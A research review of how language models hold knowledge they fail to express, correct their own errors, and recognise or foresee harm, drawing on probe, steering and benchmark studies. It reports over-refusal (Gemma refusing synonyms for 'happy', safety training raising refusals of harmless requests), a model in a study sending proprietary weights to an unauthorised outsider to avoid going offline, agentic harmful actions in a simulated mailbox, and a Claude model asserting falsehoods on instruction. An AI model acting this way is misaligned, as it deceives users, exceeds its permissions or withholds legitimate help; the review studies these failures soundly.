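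More recent evidence comes from how often models answer wrongly when they could have abstained. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in its AA-Omniscience benchmark, while Claude Opus 5 attempted 87.8%. The table compares Fable 5.1 with its predecessor and its successor. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the published figures.

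| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original set | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original set | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Harder set, October 2026 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |

When the strongest Claude models don't know an answer, they give a wrong one more often than not. But their abstentions don't seem to be random. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers than Fable 5 and 1.8 more wrong ones. If the extra answers were mostly to questions on which Fable 5 had abstained, about half of them were right, compared with about three-quarters of the answers Fable 5 gave. That would mean Fable 5 abstained on questions that were harder for it. This is only rough evidence, because Fable 5.1 may also have known more.

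How often a model abstains also depends on what its developer encourages. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, it attributed Claude 4.1 Opus's first place to a low hallucination rate and the high positions of OpenAI and xAI to accuracy. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model and answered nearly every question. Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. By contrast, Artificial Analysis puts the hallucination rates of two versions of Gemini 4 at about 4%. Abstention rates therefore reflect both what a model can detect and how willing it is to guess, and separating the two requires examining its activations.

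### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

Gekhman and colleagues define how well a model "knows" the answer to a question by how often a scoring method ranks a right answer above a wrong one, across all pairs of right and wrong answers. The Volvo question had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Scoring answers by the probability that Gemma would write them ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. Asking Gemma to judge each answer and using the probability of "True" as the score ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

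A model has hidden knowledge if the probe scores higher than every method that uses only the model's outputs. In the Volvo case, the best of those methods scored 0.625 and the probe scored 1, which is 60% higher.

The average relative gap was 40% over about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. If the best output method ranks half the pairs correctly, for example, a 40% gap means that the probe ranks 70% of them correctly. It doesn't mean that models know 40% more facts than they express. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question instead of 1,000, the gap was 12.5%.

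Gekhman and colleagues call their results a lower bound because a better probe might find more knowledge. This holds for the knowledge in the activations, but a better method of questioning the model would shrink the gap between that knowledge and what its outputs show. The probe also had an advantage over the output methods because it was trained on labelled examples.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list of candidates, and on 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. Luck probably explains some of these cases, since a random ranking with ten wrong candidates would put the right answer first one time in eleven. But 1,000 samples will often contain many more than ten different wrong answers, so luck is unlikely to explain all of them.

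Hidden knowledge improved answers only modestly. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Picking the answer the probe rated highest out of 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, while picking the most probable one gave 22.3%. A perfect judge would have reached 44.3%, so the probe achieved only about a ninth of the possible improvement. Some of the right answers it missed were probably lucky guesses.

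Models can also encode numbers that they fail to state, as they can with names. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on activations, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers. The advantage was largest for less common statistics and held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One of these reasons at length before answering, so extended reasoning doesn't necessarily bring out everything the activations contain. A linear model might do well by learning broad patterns, such as which regions are richer, without finding a stored figure. But the method also worked without any labelled examples of the statistic being estimated, which makes it less likely that the labels supplied the answer.

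Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that the most useful activations for detecting an error are those for the exact answer. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a large coastal city", these are the activations for "Sydney", not those for the end of the sentence. A probe that reads them detected errors better than existing methods did. But the signal was specific to a skill, so a probe trained on one kind of task didn't reliably work on another. A model could therefore have a usable signal for errors in recalling facts but none for errors in another kind of task. Servedio et al. (2025) add that many earlier studies used artificial statements, so their results may not carry over to text that models write themselves.

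### A fair comparison between activations and outputs

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's activations identified right answers much better than the probability the model gave to each answer's text. The strength of this evidence depends on whether that probability fairly measures what the model would say.

For each of fifty questions, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right one, then averaged the differences to get a direction. On new questions, they picked the candidate answer whose activations lay furthest along that direction. With Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, this got 66.5% of school science questions right, compared with 44.4% for picking the answer to whose text the model assigned the highest probability.

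Using wrong answers as the comparison was important. When the researchers compared right answers with a blank instead, the resulting direction scored only 27.6%, below the 44.4% from probability. It mostly detected whether any answer was present.

However, the probability of an answer's text is a poor guide to what a model would choose. It depends on how long and how common the wording is, which is why OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a much higher probability than a longer true sentence. A fairer comparison would list all the options by letter and ask the model to pick one, so that every option had an equally short label. Without that comparison, the result shows that activations contain more information than the text's probability does, but not that they contain more than the model would give if asked.

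The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. The direction got 72% to 81% of these right, compared with 29% to 40% for probability. The models might represent the truth while assigning higher probability to the popular myth. But true answers also tend to sound alike, since many deny that anything special happens. Fifty examples could be enough to fit a direction to that style. A classifier trained only on the words, like the ones Garg used, would help distinguish these explanations.

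The 40% gap is less open to this objection, because Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models whether each answer was correct, which worked better than using the answer's probability for every model and every type of question. But they asked about one candidate at a time, so the model never compared candidates as it would in a lettered multiple-choice question. That format might reveal some of the knowledge they call hidden. The knowledge would still be hidden in ordinary use, where nobody supplies a list containing the right answer.

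Activations can also improve error detection when combined with a model's output, even if they are no better than the output alone. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), researchers combined activations with everything they could learn from a model's outputs. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task that depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, because the output alone already predicted errors almost perfectly.

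### Whether a model knows more about itself than another model does

A probe can predict many errors from the difficulty of the question alone. Most models will probably answer a question about an obscure novelist incorrectly, so predicting that error requires no information about a particular model. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's activations predict its own success better than another model's activations do.

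For example, one probe was trained to predict from Llama 3.1 8B's activations whether Llama would answer a question correctly. Other probes were trained to predict the same thing from the activations of Gemma 2 9B or Qwen 2.5 7B on the same question, or from those of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for purposes such as search. All the probes read the activations at the end of the question, before any answer. If Llama's activations contain information about its own success that the other models' activations lack, the probe on Llama should predict more accurately than the others.

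On complete test sets, probes trained on a model's own activations had no clear advantage over probes trained on another model's activations in predicting whether the model would answer correctly. Llama's own probe was about level with the best outside probe on factual questions, and Qwen's was slightly worse. Gemma's own probe led by about 0.02 in AUROC, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so Gemma probably just represents the questions better.

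This comparison can hide private information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions, two models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. A probe that predicted Gemma's success perfectly from Gemma's activations would therefore also predict Llama's success correctly about 80% of the time, even though it reads nothing from Llama.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could have learned to reverse the other model's result. The table shows how far a model's own probe led the best outside probe, as a range across sets of questions.

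| Model | Facts, all questions | Facts, models disagree | Maths, models disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

When the models disagreed about facts, each model's own probe had a small but statistically significant lead on every set of questions. The lead appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model's process for recalling answers. Qwen3-32B showed the same general pattern.

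Even so, the private signal is very weak. Ashuach and colleagues also report each lead as a share of the gap between the best outside probe's score and a perfect one. These shares imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 on the factual questions where models disagreed, compared with about 0.74 to 0.80 on all factual questions. The figures are averages over layers, including early ones that may carry little signal, so the best layer would do somewhat better. But most of a probe's apparent ability to predict a model's errors seems to come from detecting which questions are hard.

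The lead may also overstate how much a model's own activations reveal. On these questions, anything Gemma's activations indicate about Gemma's success would mislead a probe that uses them to predict Llama's. Part of the lead may therefore come from errors this causes in outside probes.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reached a similar result by comparing activations with features of the question, such as its category. The activations improved predictions of whether the answer would be right by at most 3 percentage points, which was within the noise, and made them slightly worse on questions about obscure subjects. The paper sensibly suggests that a model's activations must encode its decision to refuse at some point, because the model makes that decision itself, but that the model may have no representation of whether an answer is correct, because that depends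 on the world.

The absence of any lead in mathematics is less informative than it looks. A model often gets a sum wrong because it makes a mistake partway through the working, but the probes read the activations before the working began, when there was no mistake yet to detect. A fairer test of self-knowledge in mathematics would read the activations during or after the calculation.

These findings are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe read a question together with a candidate answer. All the candidates for one question share its difficulty, so recognising a hard question doesn't help to rank them. A model could easily be bad at predicting whether it will get a question right but better at recognising the right answer when given it. That wouldn't show that the recognition relies on information only the model has, since another model's activations might rank the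 same candidates just as well.

### Mistakes in the model's own reply

If models are better at recognising correct answers than at producing them, they should be able to correct some of their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the model was asked what 1 + 1 equals. When the user's message included the answer 3, the model explained that it should be 2. When its own reply began with the same wrong answer, it stopped there without correcting it. The model had the knowledge to correct the error, since it did so when the error came from the user.

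Tsui's measure of this failure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%.

Across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning the models missed nearly two-thirds of the errors in their own replies that they could have fixed in a user's message. The errors ranged from trivial arithmetic mistakes to faulty steps in longer solutions. On tasks such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects, the average was 62.8%. Tsui could test only a few commercial models, because outsiders can't write the beginning of a reply for most of them.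 The blind spot was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. That would bring a blind spot of 64.5% down to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently work out the right answer once something made them reconsider. In ordinary use, adding "Wait" to every reply might also lead a model to abandon right answers, a risk Self-Correction Bench doesn't measure because it contains only errors.

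Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training. In most of the ordinary conversation datasets Tsui examined, at least 75% of the examples contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". People who write example answers usually remove their mistakes, so a model trained on those answers gets little practice at continuing from an error. In two large datasets of solutions written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 correction words in one dataset and 170 in the other. Training on only 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%, which supports Tsui's explanation.

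Models' activations also provide some evidence. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between errors in the model's reply and the same errors in the user's message. Steering two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along the resulting direction made them correct more of the errors in their own replies. But the model begins a new reply after an error in the user's message, whereas it is already partway through a reply when the error is its own. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of starting a new reply from the effect of whose message contains the error. "Wait" seems to work by a largely different mechanism, so this direction is not the only thing that controls correction.

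### How much of this applies to natural errors

The 64.5% figure describes errors that Tsui inserted, many of which were easy to spot. Errors that models make naturally may be harder to catch, because whatever led a model to make an error may also lead it to accept it. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. At least that share were failures of use. The rest may be failures of knowledge, or the models might have caught more of them with different prompting.

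Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest a similar proportion. The model never wrote the right answer to 56% of the questions. The probe ranked the right answer first on about 16% of those, or 9% of all questions, and some of these successes were luck. The two experiments measure different things and mostly involve small models, so the agreement may be partly coincidental. But neither supports the idea that models usually have the right answer and just fail to give it.

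Many of the remaining errors look like failures of knowledge, including those where the model recalls a strong but wrong association. Cheang and colleagues found that a model's activations during such errors largely overlap with those during correct answers. Training the model to act on internal signs of uncertainty will therefore not help much, and it would have to learn the fact or look it up.

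Current models most clearly fail to use their signals of doubt when they overstate their confidence. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Such a model has some signal of doubt but doesn't express it, like the overconfident model in the first table. The frontier models that ignored stated penalties had a related problem, since they would have scored better by discarding their less confident answers.

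Most current models reason before answering, so they probably fail to correct visible mistakes less often than Tsui's average suggests. When Tsui placed an error in reasoning models' own replies, several of the models most often began their continuation with a word of correction. That shows a habit of checking, but a model also needs some way to tell that its work is wrong. On closed-book questions about obscure facts, a model can reconsider for a long time without gaining new information.

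Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models when instructed to assert claims it recognises as false, if it judges the harm to be low. Better error detection wouldn't fix this, because the model has already detected the falsehood but gives more weight to the instruction.

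## Whether models recognise harm and foresee it

Claude Mythos 5.1 is willing to assert falsehoods when it judges the harm to be low, and how safe this is depends on how well it judges harm. There are two main views about what such judgements are based on. On one view, models have learned in post-training which requests to refuse and have no further notion of harm. On the other, they have a concept of harm, probably learned in pretraining from text about accidents, crimes and their victims, and they use it to decide what to refuse.

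A refusal does not show whether a model recognised the harm. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, therefore scores each reply separately on whether it shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withholds help. A model can warn about a hazard and help anyway, or refuse without showing that it noticed the danger. Separate scores are better than a single safety score, but a model that registered the hazard without mentioning it would still count as having missed it.

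The two views also predict different things about activations. If models have only learned to refuse, any internal signal for harm should track whether the model refuses, and it should weaken if further training makes the model comply with harmful requests. If models use a concept of harm to decide whether to refuse, the signal should track whether the request is harmful, even when the model makes the wrong decision.

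### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues read a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. They put the activations for harmful requests that the model refused in one group and those for harmless requests that it accepted in another. Then they checked which group the activations resembled when the model made a mistake.

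| The model's mistake | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting a harmful request | Resembles harmful requests | Resembles accepted requests |
| Refusing a harmless request | Resembles harmless requests | Resembles refused requests |

The models seem to register whether a request is harmful a few tokens before they decide whether to refuse it, and the decision may not match. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful requests and found that this barely changed the harm signal. That is hard to explain if the signal is only a by-product of refusing. *HARC* (2026) found the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families.

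Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, but only the harmfulness direction made them answer that a harmless request could cause harm. Zhao and colleagues also asked whether a harmful request could cause harm, and the model normally answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this to "No", as expected, but in their slides, adding the refusal direction also changed it to "No". The refusal direction probably pushes the model towards negative words of any kind, rather than making it judge the harmful request harmless. A commenter on the researchers' post about the paper similarly objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer, and the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work in this shallow way. So the test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm, but weak evidence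 on whether the refusal direction does too.

Refusal may also have more than one component. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B along a direction from ordinary requests to harmful ones while the model refused questions about itself, such as what is in its system prompt. The model still refused, but its use of words about dangerous content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. A direction that separates harmful from ordinary requests can therefore carry the style of a refusal along with any information about harm.

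Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Models may have several related signals for harm that all lead to the same kind of refusal, just as they seem to have both general and specific signals for truth.

### A filter built on the harm signal

If a model registers harm in requests that it wrongly accepts, developers could use that signal as a safety filter. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard, which flags a request if its activations are closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. Latent Guard flagged 75% of one group of harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe requests, flagged only 17.8% of them.

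A filter that flagged every request would score 100% on a test like that, so the rate of false alarms matters too. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared filters of this kind with the models' own refusals at the same rate of false alarms and found that the filters did no better.

One of the paper's examples is a request for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in the opening paragraph of an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, but Latent Guard flagged it from the activations at the end of the request, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused, calling the request to murder the words "concerning". For Gemma, Latent Guard made the same mistake as the model when it read the end of the prompt, but not when it read the end of the request. This matches the difference Zhao and colleagues found between the two positions.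 The false alarm for Llama also suggests that the signal at the end of the request is partly a response to alarming words.

### Whether the signal is harm or wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that harm probes detect little except wording. Their probes classified over 98% of requests correctly when the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, but did much worse on other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged 0.5% of the harmful requests in a new dataset and 5.4% of the harmless requests in another. Its harmful training examples were questions and its harmless ones were mostly instructions, so it may have learned to tell questions from instructions.

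The researchers then turned harmful requests into harmless ones by swapping a few words, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B that had been 99.5% accurate on one set of original requests got only 20.6% of the harmless versions right and flagged the rest as harmful. When the researchers reworded the same harmless requests, its accuracy rose to 96%. Probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets.

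Wang and colleagues also asked three models directly whether requests were safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. The researchers conclude that models do understand harm but that the probes fail to find this understanding. The claim that models understand harm needs more evidence, because these were ordinary datasets of harmful and harmless requests, which a program that only counts words can mostly sort. Asking the models about making "a bread" would have been a better test.

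The conflict with Zhao and colleagues may come partly from where each group probed the models. The probes in *False Sense of Security* mostly read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found a signal for refusal. That can't be the whole explanation, because the probes failed in much the same way on base models, which have had little or no training to refuse. The probes' training data probably matter more. If every alarming request in a dataset is harmful, a probe can do well in training without learning to distinguish alarming requests from harmful ones, just as truth probes trained without negated sentences could do well without learning the effect of "not".

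### Parameters shared across kinds of harm

A different way to separate recognition from refusal is to remove parts of a model and see which abilities survive. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did this with individual parameters. They collected harmful replies and gave each parameter the score

score = W × (change in loss per unit increase in W)

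where W is the parameter's value and the loss is −ln(probability of the harmful reply). Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the score. Suppose that W is 0.5 and that the loss changes by −0.2 per unit. The score is −0.1, so removing the parameter raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful reply about 10% less likely. The researchers set to zero the parameters that most supported harmful replies, but spared any that were also important for ordinary tasks.

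The researchers removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, which is 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful replies fell sharply, even in tests where the models could not refuse. General abilities stayed largely intact, although the models followed instructions somewhat less well. Removing parameters identified from only one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced unrelated kinds, such as hate speech. The same method couldn't remove factual knowledge without wider damage, so it can't remove every ability this selectively.

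When Orgad and colleagues removed the parameters that models use to produce harmful text, the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what was wrong with the harmful ones. When they removed the parameters for refusing instead, the models could still produce harmful replies. Recognising harm, refusing and producing harmful text therefore depend on largely different parameters, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the view that models have only learned to refuse.

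The parameters shared across different kinds of harm may still owe more to refusal training than to a concept of harm. In saved copies of OLMo 3 7B, these parameters became clearly separable only once training reached the stage that rewards preferred answers over worse ones. Across models, those that refused more also showed greater separability. Removing the parameters also made models refuse harmless questions about money more often, and such questions are close to topics that developers train models to avoid. The mechanism may group together whatever developers have taught the model not to write.

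### Alarming wording and harmful outcomes

To recognise that a request is harmful, a model may only need to classify it, but to foresee harm it must work out what would happen if someone acted on the answer. *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, by Wu, Quan and colleagues, tests an ability between the two, using 600 requests that vary wording and outcome separately. Each request combines a background sentence that sounds either alarming or innocent with a question whose answer is either harmful or harmless.

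| | Harmless outcome | Harmful outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Innocent wording | The model should answer, and usually has no reason not to | The model should refuse, but the wording gives no warning |
| Alarming wording | The model should answer, and refusing is over-refusal | The model should refuse, and the wording makes this easy |

Gemma's refusal to supply synonyms for "happy" belongs in the bottom left cell. That cell and the top right are the informative ones, because in both the wording of a request suggests the opposite of its outcome. Across twelve open models, those that gave fewer unsafe answers in the top right tended to refuse more harmless requests in the bottom left. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of consequence-blindness.

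The sum of a model's two error rates measures how well it judged requests by their outcome. A model that judged only by wording would get both kinds of request wrong every time, for a total of 200. One that refused at random would total 100, whatever its rate of refusal, and one that judged perfectly by outcome would total 0. The twelve models' totals ranged from 58 for a version of Qwen3-30B to 92 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All of them therefore took some account of the outcome, though several did little better than chance. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none has more than 32 billion parameters.

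The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 answers that reason about the consequences of each request. For comparison, they trained other copies either on answers with more general reasoning about safety or on those answers with the reasoning removed.

| Training | Unsafe answers | Over-refusals | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 86.6 |
| Safety answers without reasoning | 14.8% | 68.8% | 83.6 |
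| General safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 74.5 |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 69.9 |

Unsafe answers fell by 44 percentage points, but over-refusals rose by 27, so more than half of the apparent gain came from refusing more. The total still fell, so the model did get better at judging outcomes, but most of that improvement also appeared with general safety reasoning. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. On a separate test of over-refusal, the training made Qwen answer slightly more of the harmless requests and Mistral slightly fewer. The paper's claim that the training reduces over-refusal is therefore true only of some tests and models.

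Qwen's activations contained more information about outcomes than its answers showed. Wu and colleagues trained a probe only on requests whose wording and outcome agreed, then tested it on requests where they disagreed. In the middle layers, the probe separated harmful from harmless outcomes almost perfectly. It could have learned to rely on wording, which predicted the training labels just as well, so its success is better evidence than an ordinary probe would give. But the alarming words and the harmful question were in different sentences. That makes harmful and harmless outcomes easier to separate than in a phrase like "kill a Python process", where the word that sounds dangerous is itself harmless.

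Models can also make more use of what they know when asked to check. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) showed reasoning models their own reasoning about harmful requests and asked them to audit it. The models identified a safety risk in 45% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the test, although they had often gone on to give unsafe answers. This resembles how "Wait" led models to correct their mistakes. But a request for a safety audit strongly hints that something is wrong, and a model might also find risks in harmless requests if asked to look.

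### Trading harm against a goal

A prompt can also state the consequences, which removes the need for foresight. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers had models write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, sometimes telling them that the work would benefit a harmful cause. Excluding refusals, the texts for harmful causes won 40.5% of comparisons with texts written without such a cause, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The harmful causes therefore affected the models' work even when they complied. But the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the result could reflect learned aversions to those particular causes.

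The severity scale that Jaipersaud and Creager found in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct covers a wider range of harms. They compared 22 harms in pairs and gave each one a severity v so that

probability that the model calls A worse than B ≈ sigmoid(v for A − v for B)

If A has a severity of 3 and B a severity of 1, the model should call A worse about 88% of the time. The scale matched 98% of the model's preferences and correctly predicted its choice in 96% of the pairs that the researchers had left out when fitting the scale. Unrelated rules about what to refuse would probably not produce such a consistent ranking.

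In the conflicts between goals and harms, which paired 18 of the harms with 14 goals, adding the effects of goal importance and harm severity explained about 56% of the variation in the model's choices. Some people refuse to trade a human life for any amount of money. Jaipersaud and Creager looked for similar limits in the model by including a separate adjustment for each category of harm, such as deception or coercion. This raised the figure only to 59%, so there was little sign that the model refused any whole category of harm regardless of the goal.

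When Qwen had to choose and then act, it took the harmful action nearly every time in 135 of the 252 conflicts, and almost never in 62. In one conflict, it could avoid ten minutes offline only by sending proprietary model weights (a company's confidential parameters) to an unauthorised outsider, and it gave that option a probability of 0.84. Qwen could evidently rank harms by severity without giving severity much weight in its choices. However, the prompts were very short and offered only two options, and Qwen may have treated them as hypothetical.

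The same conflict produced different results in a longer fictional scenario. When the model had to pick one of two lettered options, the probability of the harmful one was below 0.001. When it could describe its next step freely, it chose to send the weights to the outsider in all ten replies, and it did the same in all ten when it had to act through a tool. The harmful lettered option explicitly described the recipient as unauthorised. In the other versions, the model had to connect a sentence about who could receive the file with a suggestion about where to send it. It may therefore have failed to recognise the harm, which would fit consequence-blindness better than a change in its priorities.

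Across 94 conflicts, the model gave the harmful option an average probability of 37.5% when the options were lettered. It took that option in 47.8% of free replies and 73.8% of tool calls. The wording of the options can't explain the increase from free replies to tool calls, because both used the same scenario. Asking a model what it would do may therefore underestimate how often it takes the harmful option when using tools.

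### Why harm became rarer when the facts were hidden

Jaipersaud and Creager next put the conflicts into a simulated mailbox that the model used over several turns. In the easiest version, the messages were already open and a note named the harmful action as the only way to keep the goal. The next version left out the note, so the model had to infer the action from the messages. In the hardest version, the model also had to find and open the messages. Readers can calculate the shares below from the published figures.

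| What the model had to do | Harmful action | Refusal | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether to act | 45.3% | 31.5% | 23.2% |
| Infer the action as well | 25.4% | 33.1% | 41.5% |
| Find the facts as well | 2.8% | 13.0% | 84.2% |

Without the refusal figures, the fall in harmful actions from 45% to 3% could be mistaken for growing restraint. Greater restraint should have raised refusals, but they hardly changed when the model had to infer the action, and they fell by more than half when it had to find the facts. In the hardest version, the model could not properly attempt the harmful action until it had opened the messages containing the necessary identifiers. It also had to notice the threat to its goal and see how the action would remove it. Missing any of these steps prevented the harm without the model deciding against it.

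Besides such failures, the "neither" column includes runs in which the model took a safe alternative or passed the problem to someone else, and some of those may have been deliberate. Among the runs that ended in harm or refusal, the share of refusals also rose, but the researchers note that this rise might not hold for other goals and harms. The labels in the middle row are the least reliable, since one of the researchers checked ten runs from that version and agreed with the automated judge on only six.

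These findings cover one model from 2024, and others may weigh harms quite differently, but the method applies more generally. A low rate of harmful actions is reassuring only if the model understood the situation and declined to cause harm, because a more capable model would find the facts more often.

### Foreseeing the effects of advice

*SAGE-Eval* tests whether models notice hazards in innocent questions, such as one from a parent who plans to pack melon balls for a 10-month-old's lunch and wants ideas for other foods. A good answer starts with a warning that melon balls are a choking hazard. The test turns 104 safety facts from reputable organisations into 10,428 scenarios in seven areas, including medicine and outdoor activities. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the test for 58% of the facts, and more capable models did only slightly better than less capable ones.

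This is a useful test of the two views because refusing doesn't help the parent. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) notes in its instructions to a model that a refusal leaves the user uninformed about the risk. Learning only which requests to refuse would not teach a model to warn the parent. But a warning doesn't prove that the model predicted anything. The facts in the test are well documented, so the model may have recalled an association between melon balls, babies and choking warnings.

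How bad 58% is depends on what counts as passing. *On-Policy Consistency Training* uses a curve:

S(τ) = share of facts on which the model passes at least a fraction τ of the scenarios

Suppose a model gives the right warning in 100%, 95% and 60% of the scenarios for three facts. S(0.9) is 2/3, because two of the facts reach 90%, but S(1) is only 1/3. With about 100 scenarios per fact, a model that gave the warning 99% of the time, independently in each scenario, would pass every scenario for only about 37% of the facts. A score can therefore be low because the model lacks information about a hazard or because it occasionally omits the warning. The paper's training method is meant to reduce these omissions. It adds an instruction to include relevant safety information to one copy of the prompt, and trains the model to behave similarly without the instruction.

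Other advice is harmful only in a particular person's circumstances. *HelpBench* (2026) found that about one in ten answers to questions on privacy, safety and security contained potentially problematic or harmful advice, often because the model gave too little weight to the context. The paper suggests that models should sometimes ask about a user's situation before answering. To do this, a model must notice which missing facts could make its advice dangerous. A test of single answers gives it little chance to ask about them.

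Delayed effects are even harder to test. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for people's well-being, says that tests of a single conversation miss harms that build up over time, such as regret, entrenched beliefs and over-reliance on the model. Each reply might look fine on its own. This objection also applies to *SAGE-Eval* and the requests with alarming wording, because in both the harm follows fairly directly from one answer.

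*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) comes closer by asking people to rank pieces of advice twice, once by what the person seeking advice would most want to hear and once by what would help that person make progress in the longer term. This separates comfort from benefit, but the longer-term ranking is still the raters' prediction, because nobody followed the advice to see what happened.

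To test foresight directly, researchers could have models predict the effects of different pieces of advice, then give each piece to a randomly chosen group, follow the groups for several months and compare the outcomes with the predictions. They should include advice that affects other people, such as a patient's family or an employee's colleagues, since an answer can help the person who asked and harm someone who didn't. The test would be slow and expensive, and researchers couldn't ethically use advice that they expected to be seriously harmful.

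### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Harm is also harder to label than truth. Researchers who train a truth probe can check whether Paris is in France, but to label harm they often have to weigh several factors. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes, lists the probability, severity and reversibility of a harm, as well as how many people it affects, whether they consented and how directly Claude would cause it. Two people could agree on all of these and still disagree about whether Claude should help, because one cares more about consent and the other about severity.

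Whether an answer is harmful also depends on who receives it. A recipe with whole cherry tomatoes is fine for most adults but dangerous for a toddler. A true answer can be harmful too. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots regularly, one participant described being told to use ethanol on frogs to make sure they were sterile. The treatment would have killed the frogs, but a perfect truth signal wouldn't have prevented the advice, because ethanol does kill microbes.

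People sometimes disagree about whether caution is itself a harm. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models' relationship advice with that of an online community. The models hedged most on topics such as abuse and threats to safety, where the community most strongly favoured leaving. Someone who thinks outsiders shouldn't push people into life-changing decisions will see the hedging as responsible, while someone who thinks a person in danger needs a clear answer will see it as harmful. A probe trained on either person's labels could be very accurate by that person's standard and wrong by the other's.

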